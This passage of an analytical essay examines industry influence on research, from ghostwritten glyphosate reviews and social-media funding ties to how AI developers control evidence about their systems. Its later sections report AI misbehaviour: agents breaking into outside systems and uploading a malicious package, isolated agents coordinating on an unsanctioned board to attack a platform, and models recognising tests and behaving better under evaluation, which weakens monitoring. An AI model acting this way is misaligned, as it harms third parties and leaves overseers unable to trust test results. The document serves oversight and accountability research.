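Because passive smoking is harmful, these figures also indicate how little evidence the affiliated authors' reassurance provided. They concluded "not harmful" 94% of the time when the harm was real, and could have done so at most 100% of the time if there had been none. Their conclusion should therefore multiply a reader's odds that passive smoking is harmless by at most about 1.07. The other authors concluded "not harmful" 13% of the time, so the limit for them is about 7.5. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that passive smoking was harmless would raise it to at most 52% after reading an affiliated author,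 and at most 88% after reading an unaffiliated one. But readers could make this correction only if they knew who had funded an article, and three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding.

### The ghost-written review of glyphosate

Ghost-writing, in which a company drafts a paper and outside scientists sign it, leaves readers even worse off. In 2000 the journal Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology published a review of Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate-based weedkiller. The named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" under expected conditions of use. They thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions" but listed none of them as authors.

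In 2017 a lawsuit made Monsanto emails public. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes one in which an employee proposed saving money on a new paper "by us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the review's acknowledgements described the company's role properly. Williams's college said in 2017 that it had found no evidence of a breach of its ghostwriting policy.

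The oil companies had wanted doubt, whereas Monsanto wanted a firm verdict on its weedkiller, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to reassess every 15 years. Another Monsanto employee hoped the review would become "'the' reference" on the subject.

Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, the historian who co-wrote the ExxonMobil studies, summarised their research on the influence of the ghostwritten glyphosate review in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). The review was among the 0.1% most-cited academic works on glyphosate, and the great majority of papers that cited it did not mention its origin. Public-health agencies in the United States and New Zealand continued to cite it without a caveat after 2017. When some Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, more senior editors removed it. The review's defenders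 pointed out that it had passed peer review and had not been retracted.

Nobody had asked the journal to retract the review until Kaurov and Oreskes did in July 2025. Theirs was the first complaint to reach Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two chief editors. He retracted the review that November, citing the apparent role of Monsanto's employees and the authors' reliance on the company's unpublished studies when others existed.

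The review's effect on regulators' decisions is uncertain, since citations measure only how widely people used it. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that its experts knew of the link to Monsanto, and that this review and one other were two of about 700 references on toxicity to mammals. Bayer quoted the statement to AgFunderNews for *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*. In Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, however, the toxicologist Ian Shaw pointed to a 2016 assessment for New Zealand's regulator that cited the review and reached a similar conclusion. Shaw thinks the review influenced the assessment.

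The retraction does not prove that glyphosate is dangerous. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while regulators in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere consider it safe when used as directed. Christopher Borgert, a consultant whose clients have included Monsanto and Bayer, organised a protest by 66 researchers who say the journal had no scientific grounds for the retraction. In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), he argued that academics are also biased, because a scientist whose long study finds no harm will struggle to publish it or win the next grant.

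Borgert's point is valid for every study of the sponsorship effect, because these studies measure a difference between two groups, and the independent group may also be wrong. The point is a weaker defence of the review itself, because readers can allow for a professor's ambitions but not for those of an author who isn't named.

Regulators do not always change course when they learn that a paper was ghost-written. The EPA knew for nearly a decade that Monsanto had ghost-written an influential 2013 paper, and kept relying on it without telling the public, according to an internal memo obtained by Mother Jones and reported in SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026). The paper appears to be one by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Kirkland denied any ghost-writing in Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety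 over ghostwriting claims* (2026).

### Ties in research on social media

Ghost-writing usually comes to light only through a leak or a lawsuit, but grants, jobs and joint papers often leave a public record. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, used such records to look for ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, which all own social media platforms. They examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in Science, Nature, PNAS and some of their sister journals. They counted a tie as *disclosable* if, within the period covered by the journal's disclosure rules, an author had received funding from one of the companies, worked for it or published with its employees. That period is three years for Nature, four for PNAS and five for Science.

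| What they counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% of 295 |
| Papers that declared a competing interest | 13% of 295 |
| Papers in which a reader could find a tie anywhere in the text | 20% of 295 |
| Papers with a disclosable tie | 49% of 295 |
| Papers with a disclosable tie, among those declaring no competing interests | 42% of 227 |
| Authors with a disclosable tie | 21% of 1,210 |
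| Academic editors with a disclosable tie | 34% of 80 |
| Papers handled by an editor with a disclosable tie | 35% of 167 |
| Named peer reviewers with a disclosable tie | 30% of 82 |

Half the papers have a tie although only a fifth of the authors do, partly because a paper counts as tied if any one of its authors is, and partly because authors with ties tend to publish a lot. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author was funded by or worked with each company. The average was 1.27 company-years per author and the maximum was 33, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with three or more of these papers probably had a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. A government that chose a panel on social media by eminence alone would therefore appoint mostly people with ties to the companies.

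None of the editors' ties appeared in the published papers. Editors are supposed to pass papers by their current or recent co-authors to someone else, but such papers made up 11% of those handled by editors with ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found none among the papers handled by editors without ties.

The counts are probably too low. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs against public records, only 14% of the years of company funding on the CVs showed up in the records. However, their definition of a tie is broad. The most common tie was a joint publication with a company employee, which counted whether or not the company's platform came up in the paper, so some ties could hardly have affected anyone's judgement. They withheld their data to protect the people in it, so outsiders cannot easily check how many. They also declare some links of their own, including Microsoft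 funding for a research centre that two of them belong to.

Their most striking estimate is that about 80% of the papers had a tie somewhere among authors, editors or reviewers. They call this "industrial saturation". They start from 194 papers with known ties among authors or editors, or 66% of the total. For the other 101, they have to guess about the reviewers, who are mostly anonymous. Only 49 papers named any, 82 people in all, and 29.9% of these had ties. If every paper has two reviewers, and each has a 29.9% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one has a tie is

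1 − (1 − 0.299)² ≈ 51%

Counting half of the 101 papers would add about 51 to the total and bring the share to 83%. The published figure is 79.9%, with an interval of 74 to 85%. The gap may come from a miscount, because about 175 papers with known ties, instead of 194, would give almost exactly 80%.

The last part of the estimate therefore depends on 82 reviewers who agreed to be named and may not resemble those who didn't. If the true share of reviewers with ties were 20%, the total would be 78%, and if it were 40%, the total would be 88%. The total changes little because most of it comes from authors and editors. The meaning of "saturation" is more open to dispute. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that at most one paper in five is likely to be independent of industry influence, but they measured ties, which include things that are not influence, such as an old paper a reviewer wrote with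 a Google engineer.

They also sorted the papers into five topics based on the literature each paper cited. Ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. Companies may prefer studies of their users' behaviour to studies of their products' design, or they may fund people who were already interested in users; the data are consistent with both explanations. There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics, but they received about half as many citations per paper.

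Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not compare the findings of papers with company ties to those of independent papers. An earlier article, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of how findings can tilt without fraud. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. In studies of the 2020 US election conducted jointly with academics, the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. One result was a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform. Its p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after, so they treated it as not significant, although it would have passed the 0.1 threshold. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and neither choice is wrong alone. But a company that is lenient about benefits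 and strict about harms will publish research that makes its product look better than it is.

### Ties in AI research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla were early to argue that technology companies influence academia much as tobacco companies did. They wrote that funding lets companies appear socially responsible, affect universities' decisions, steer individual scientists' plans and find receptive academics. In their best-known count, 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. The comparison with tobacco suggests what to look for, but using similar methods does not prove that technology companies have had similar effects.

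Later counts of company ties depend on how a tie is defined. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company funding. The share with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), Bosten and Kleinberg looked instead at where authors worked. They found that 27.65% of papers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, had an author from industry between 2000 and 2024, and more than a third did in 2024.

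Bosten and Kleinberg treat every paper with a company affiliation as having a conflict of interest. That is reasonable, because a stake in the results creates a risk of bias even if no bias occurs. But readers can see these affiliations, unlike most of the ties in social media research. Nobody has yet searched AI researchers' histories for undeclared ties as thoroughly as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did for social media. The acknowledgements that Gnewuch and Ruas used can give only a lower bound on how common ties are.

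Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out the 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on what is done before release, testing systems and training them to behave as intended. Research on bias had come to be done almost entirely at universities.

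Strauss and colleagues say that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI in use, because only 4% of company papers dealt with matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. Academics neglected these risks nearly as much, covering them in 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the companies' choices, but also point out that academics lack data on deployed systems. The shift in topic also differs from the one in social media research, because AI companies publish a great deal about the product itself, though mostly about how it behaves in the laboratory.

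### Do companies fund the better researchers?

People often reply to such counts that companies hire and fund the best people, so ties to them are a sign of quality. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study with researchers on AI safety and ethics, one participant complained that everyone believes the AI labs "have the best scientists, so they know what they're talking about". Other participants doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research.

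Citation counts give the reply some support. Among the papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, 12% of those with company funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, company papers on generative AI averaged about 78 citations and university papers about 22, with credit for joint papers divided. But companies also have more data, more computing power and bigger publicity departments, all of which attract citations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media papers with company ties had roughly twice the impact of independent ones, but could not say why.

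Medicine offers a better test because researchers can compare the quality of the work directly. Sponsored trials were at least as well run as the others on most measures, but they still favoured the sponsor more often. Good researchers therefore do not prevent the sponsorship effect, and a company can practise industrial selection even if it funds only excellent scientists.

### The missing comparison for AI safety

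All these AI studies count ties, topics or citations. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study comparing the safety findings or risk estimates of company-tied and independent AI researchers. Strauss and colleagues come closest, but they did not record what the papers concluded. Anyone who says that AI companies' money has made safety research more reassuring is therefore arguing by analogy with medicine and tobacco.

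Such a comparison looks feasible. Coders who did not know where the authors worked could label each paper by whether it found a system safe, which would avoid the main complaint against the ExxonMobil study. If 60% of independent papers were favourable and company ties had as large an effect as in drug trials, about 130 papers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Strauss and colleagues' sample has 383 company papers and 795 university papers, but probably only a minority reach a conclusion about a particular system's safety. AI papers also vary more than drug trials, and outsiders often cannot test the same version of a system under the same conditions as the company.

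The result would be hard to interpret either way. If researchers with company ties were more reassuring, they might have been influenced, or they might know more about their systems. Even a strong association would not show that any particular finding was wrong, only how much to discount it before checking. Ties might also make researchers' findings more alarming. A drug company seldom gains by calling its drug dangerous, but an AI developer may impress investors by describing its system as dangerously powerful. People who worry about AI may also choose to work on safety at a developer, which would raise the average risk estimate among employees even if working there made each of them less worried. To separate these effects, researchers would have to ask the same people for their estimates before, during and after their time at a company.

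## Case reports: how AI developers control the evidence about their own systems

AI developers have much more control over the evidence about their systems than oil companies had over the evidence about the climate. Anyone with suitable instruments can measure the atmosphere, and weather services around the world had collected the temperature record. ExxonMobil could dispute that record, or advertise a misleading part of it, but could not keep it from anyone. Outsiders can put questions to an AI system once it is on sale, and can look inside it if the developer publishes the model. But the training records, the logs of what a system does inside the company, and the systems not yet released belong to the developer. In their 2025 article on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues ask readers to imagine that only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate,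 and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private.

Nobody outside the AI companies can survey the evidence they hold, so what is known about how they control it comes from individual cases, usually made public by a leak, a hearing or a persistent outsider. Like the fossil-fuel documents, a well-documented case shows that a company can influence the evidence in a particular way, but not how common the practice is.

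| Means of influence | How it works | Documented case | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld research | The company keeps its findings private or stops staff from recording them | Meta's studies of children in virtual reality | Virtual reality and social media |
| Conditional access | Outsiders get data only on the company's terms | Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election | Social media |
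| Selective reporting | The company runs many tests and publishes the best result | Private testing on a public leaderboard | AI capability |
| Undisclosed funding | Readers don't know who paid for a test | OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark | AI capability |
| Relabelling | The company presents a gain in general ability as a gain in safety | Safety tests that mostly measure ability | AI safety |

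Only the last of these cases directly concerns AI safety. The others show what technology companies have done, or allegedly done, when a finding mattered to their business.

### Withheld research

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers accused the company of suppressing its findings about risks to children using its virtual-reality headsets. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified at the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025). The six alleged that Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes veto safety research after Congress scrutinised the company in 2021, according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). They said the lawyers wanted to "establish plausible deniability".

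The most specific allegation concerns an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy told Sattizahn that strangers had sexually propositioned him and a younger sibling through the headsets. Sattizahn says a supervisor then ordered the recording deleted (PBS, *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*).

Meta replied that the allegations were "stitched together" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?*). It also said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy, and that it had no blanket prohibition on research about children under 13. In written answers to the senators, Sattizahn (2025) responded that the boy's mother had given informed and verifiable consent, so privacy law did not require Meta to delete anything. He added that the six had never alleged a blanket prohibition.

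Privacy could explain why a company would delete a recording of a child, but not why lawyers edited researchers' reports, if they did. The six gave Congress internal documents, which makes their account stronger than memory alone, but they chose which documents to give. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) makes the broadest charge, that Meta manipulated research to hide dangers to "billions" of people, and one German interview is not enough to support it.

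Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to another allegation, that Meta's lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children who used the headsets. Not collecting data would be harder to detect than deleting it, because there would be no results to leak. Leaks also depend on employees willing to take risks. In July 2026 Grassley (2026), the senator who chairs the committee, wrote to Meta about alleged retaliation against two of the six.

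The best-known case in AI is from 2020, when Timnit Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Gebru says that Google fired her. Google said that she had resigned and that the paper ignored relevant research. The paper appeared the following year, so if Google was trying to suppress the criticism, it failed. But the paper relied on published work, which Google could not have withheld, unlike the results of its own tests.

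### Access on the company's terms

During the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram users. In one, they replaced the usual algorithmic feed with posts in chronological order and measured whether users' political attitudes changed. The project gave outside researchers more access to the company's platforms than they had had before.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the two academics in charge already had ties to Meta, that they could choose their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and that Meta had to approve every experimental design. Michael Wagner, a communication professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics could analyse the data freely, but Meta decided what they could access and which designs they could use.

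The team registered its plans in advance and cited this as an assurance that it had hidden no results. It often departed from those plans, and in one study it disclosed three dozen changes. At publication, it did not disclose that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the experiments. These measures reduced the amount of such content that users saw.

An experiment that compares the normal feed with another one measures the effect of the normal feed as it was at the time. If Meta had made that feed cleaner than usual, a finding that it did little harm may not apply to an ordinary month. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken this to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures their pollution. The comparison suggests that Meta was trying to influence the results, which the evidence doesn't establish. Meta had a good reason to limit incitement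 around a tense election whether or not researchers were watching. But nobody told the reviewers and editors about the measures, which they needed to take into account.

A company can also share data on terms that exclude the most likely source of harm. In a later project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data on teenage users. The terms bar the researchers from asking which posts the teenagers saw, engaged with or shared. Meta's own researchers had examined the posts teenagers saw, and found that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, against 3.3% for other teenagers. Outside researchers could not discover this pattern under the project's terms.

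Outsiders also cannot check the data they receive. In Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing programme, academics waited almost two years for data from Facebook. After publishing several papers, they learned that the data lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Facebook had left these users out on purpose, but a deliberate omission would have looked the same to outsiders.

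### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A leaderboard run by someone else should make it harder for a developer to publish only its best results, as in the example of the clean batches. Chatbot Arena was the most widely watched AI leaderboard for several years. Users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and the operators use the votes to score each model.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for the developer Cohere, reported that the operators of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard let some companies test unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect the rankings, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with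 several other companies' models in between. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score can therefore gain some places by chance alone.

The operators answered that the study contained factual errors and that their rules on private testing were public. They said that any developer could submit versions, and that developers who chose to submit fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use.

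The operators' reply is partly sound. If the 27 versions really differed in quality, Meta was choosing its best product, and that product's score would be roughly right. The score is inflated to the extent that Meta chose a lucky version, and new votes would slowly correct that. The reply is weaker on disclosure, because readers who saw a single score could not tell whether it was the only one or the best of 27. They need to know how many versions were tested to judge how much luck to allow for.

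Meta caused a separate problem by submitting a specially tuned version of its new model instead of the one it released, as *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) describes. Meta's announcement labelled the tuned version "experimental", but many readers took its high rank for that of the released model. When the operators tested the released model, it ranked far lower.

All of this concerns tests of how well chatbots please users. Developers might have even more reason to choose which safety test results they publish, because a bad score could delay a release. However, no study comparable to *The Leaderboard Illusion* has counted private safety tests.

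### The FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper only after that announcement. It emerged in January that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of them, with their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

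Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch had made a mistake by not insisting on more openness. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

No evidence has appeared that OpenAI broke the agreement. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. This does not prove cheating either, because the public version was a different model, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing time in its own test, and the two tests used different selections of problems. If readers had known about the funding in December, they could have asked about these things before repeating the 25% figure.

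FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, and OpenAI had an interest in a high score. The same arrangement would be more worrying for a test of whether a system is dangerous. A developer that paid for such a test and held the answers could train its system to pass, and outsiders who didn't know about the developer's role would treat the result as independent.

### Capability presented as safety

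A developer can also present a real improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper of that title. They combined the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each of a range of safety tests.

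Scores on many safety tests closely tracked models' general capability. The correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, for a test of moral judgement and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer that made its model more knowledgeable would raise both scores without doing any work on safety. But more capable models did worse on tests of whether they held knowledge useful for making weapons, and scores on some bias tests had little to do with capability.

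A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer for someone who asks it about medicine, whatever caused the improvement. The score becomes misleading when a developer attributes it to its safety research or cites it as a sign that safety is keeping pace with capability. Ren and colleagues showed that many tests could be misused this way, but did not count how often developers do it.

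Some of the same researchers later built a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), they first asked a model neutrally what it took to be true, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a developer could have shown progress by reporting accuracy but not by reporting honesty under pressure.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

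The fullest public comparison of a developer's evidence with its conclusions concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its systems as of 15 July. One part covered misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

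Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they could not do much harm without someone noticing. It estimates that the expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about is low, and that the models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. If it is wrong about this, the report says, Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

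Much of the argument depends on the third claim, which Anthropic based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, details of how it had trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. The evidence from earlier models is partly circular. It counts only if Anthropic would have noticed anything badly wrong with them, and Anthropic had examined them with similar methods. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may have caught errors but did not make the assessment more independent.

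On 20 October, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, published its view. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test the models or question staff as employees could.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

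A reader can accept a conclusion while rejecting most of the support for it, as some invented figures show. Suppose a catastrophe requires that the model is severely misaligned, that it is capable enough, and that the safeguards fail. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of severe misalignment anywhere from 1% to 30%, and the probability that the safeguards fail anywhere from 10% to 50%. If the chance that the model is capable enough is 1%, the overall risk is between 0.001% and 0.15%, which is low enough that nobody has to settle the other two questions. If the chance is 50% for a later model, the risk is between 0.05% and 7.5%, and it matters a great deal who is right about the safeguards.

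METR's agreement therefore applies only to the models of July 2026, since developers are working to make their successors more capable. A reader who remembers only that an outside reviewer agreed with Anthropic will take away much more reassurance than METR offered.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This did not change their overall conclusion, which depended on the models' capability, but it did change the assessment of a safeguard that Anthropic will need when its models become more capable. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving the examples out, since describing how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. Even so, readers who relied on the public version would have thought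 the monitoring better than it was.

Anthropic could have kept this from the public, because it had the right to veto the review and to remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented, none of which affected the conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but the review's independence still depended on Anthropic's permission, and readers know how Anthropic used its veto only because METR told them.

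### Agreement with the answer, doubts about the evidence

METR (2026) had raised similar objections in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which can matter in a small survey.

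METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic miscounted on purpose, but the error favoured the company, and outsiders learned of it only because a reviewer had access to the survey.

By November METR had far more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would see nearly as much as employees do and would publish its results. Anthropic said it was not publishing everything itself because some information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

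The team first examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the company. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this risk.

Outsiders can do little to check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and METR's critics and Anthropic's might both accept it, since a faster race would add to the risk. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,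 so readers have to trust METR's judgement where another expert might have disagreed.

Under the new terms, METR may at least disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can take the missing evidence into account, as they can with the register of test batches.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is not enough. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, so an auditor's verdict means little. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, which would also help the public recognise an evaluator who is too friendly to the company. The November redactions suggest that developers will be most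 resistant to publishing the most informative evidence.

### Disclosures against interest

Developers also publish findings that make them look bad, which a company bent on reassurance would avoid. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had shown misaligned behaviour by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

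Anthropic published the facts about the incidents but was less forthright in a letter to Congress, where it gave the more reassuring interpretation. It called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed in October that it could have handled the matter better.

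In the August risk report, Anthropic also admitted that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, it had not screened its contractors' chats with the filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious disclosure in the report, but notes that most of the press led with the misalignment rating. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions, including that a group of agents had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and that Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour in one training run.

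OpenAI let METR investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Cotra says the investigators published their methods, though not their prompts or code, and that a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

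These disclosures are hard to reconcile with a simple story in which AI companies behave as the tobacco companies did. No tobacco company in the 1960s published an account of its product's failures as detailed as Anthropic's. However, there are less flattering explanations for the disclosures. One is that the companies whose systems the models entered might have made the break-ins public anyway. Hiscott mentions a cynical reading in which developers stress the dangers of AI to present themselves as the only people able to manage it, which could give them more say over their own regulation. Reporting a break-in also advertises how capable the model is.

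That last motive hardly explains the disclosure of the missing filters, which reflected badly on Anthropic and impressed nobody. The disclosure is good evidence that the lapse occurred, since the company had no reason to invent it, but weak evidence that Anthropic has disclosed everything of similar importance. A developer that admits to five failures may have had twenty and chosen the ones that were likely to come out. Only someone with access to the company's records could tell, and METR's reviewers found that the unpublished examples looked worse than the published ones.

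### When the model suspects a test

Tests can also give false reassurance unintentionally. A language model can often detect that it is being tested because the tasks are artificial or the stakes are too neatly arranged. If it behaves better when it detects these signs, its test results will look better than its behavior in ordinary use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to tell which was which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, and the human comparison group about 92%. That model is now well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better at this. Needham and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise a test, not whether they behaved differently in one.

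Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of tasks it recognises as tests, and it recognises nine tests in ten. The developer will then measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, about a fifth of the true figure. Running more tests will only make the estimate more precise around 1.9%, and registering the tests in advance and publishing every result won't correct it. An independent evaluator using the same tests would get the same wrong answer, and the agreement would make that answer more convincing.

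Anthropic acknowledges in the limitations of its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This was also METR (2026)'s main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report in March on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Training can make the problem worse. Cotra points out that when a model does well on a developer's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has improved its behaviour or only taught it to do well on such tests.

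Records of ordinary use would be better evidence, since a model is less likely to classify real work as a test. Most of those records are in the developers' logs, and outside evaluators can read them only if the developer agrees.

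## Lobbying records and text studies: what AI companies tell governments about risk

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked whether anyone would use doubt about superintelligence the way cigarette companies had used doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a question better, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for other purposes. He took no side on whether superintelligence was possible or dangerous, and he allowed that politicised doubt might do some good if it blocked bad regulation.

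At the time, Baum found no organised campaign. Sceptics were not buying advertisements, and they seldom attacked the scholars they disagreed with. He found only hints of a campaign. Some AI researchers played down grand predictions because earlier ones had ended in disappointment and funding cuts, and a few executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, dismissed the danger while their companies had reason to fear regulation. But Baum thought a campaign could come, and could work even better than earlier campaigns, because large profits were at stake, there was already plenty of scepticism to draw on, and research would not soon remove the uncertainty.

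### Baum's conditions in 2026

Companies have generally spread doubt only when regulation threatened their profits, and in 2018 nobody knew how profitable advanced AI would be. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, a 2026 study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political spending, puts the American AI market's 2025 revenue at about $41 billion and the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each.

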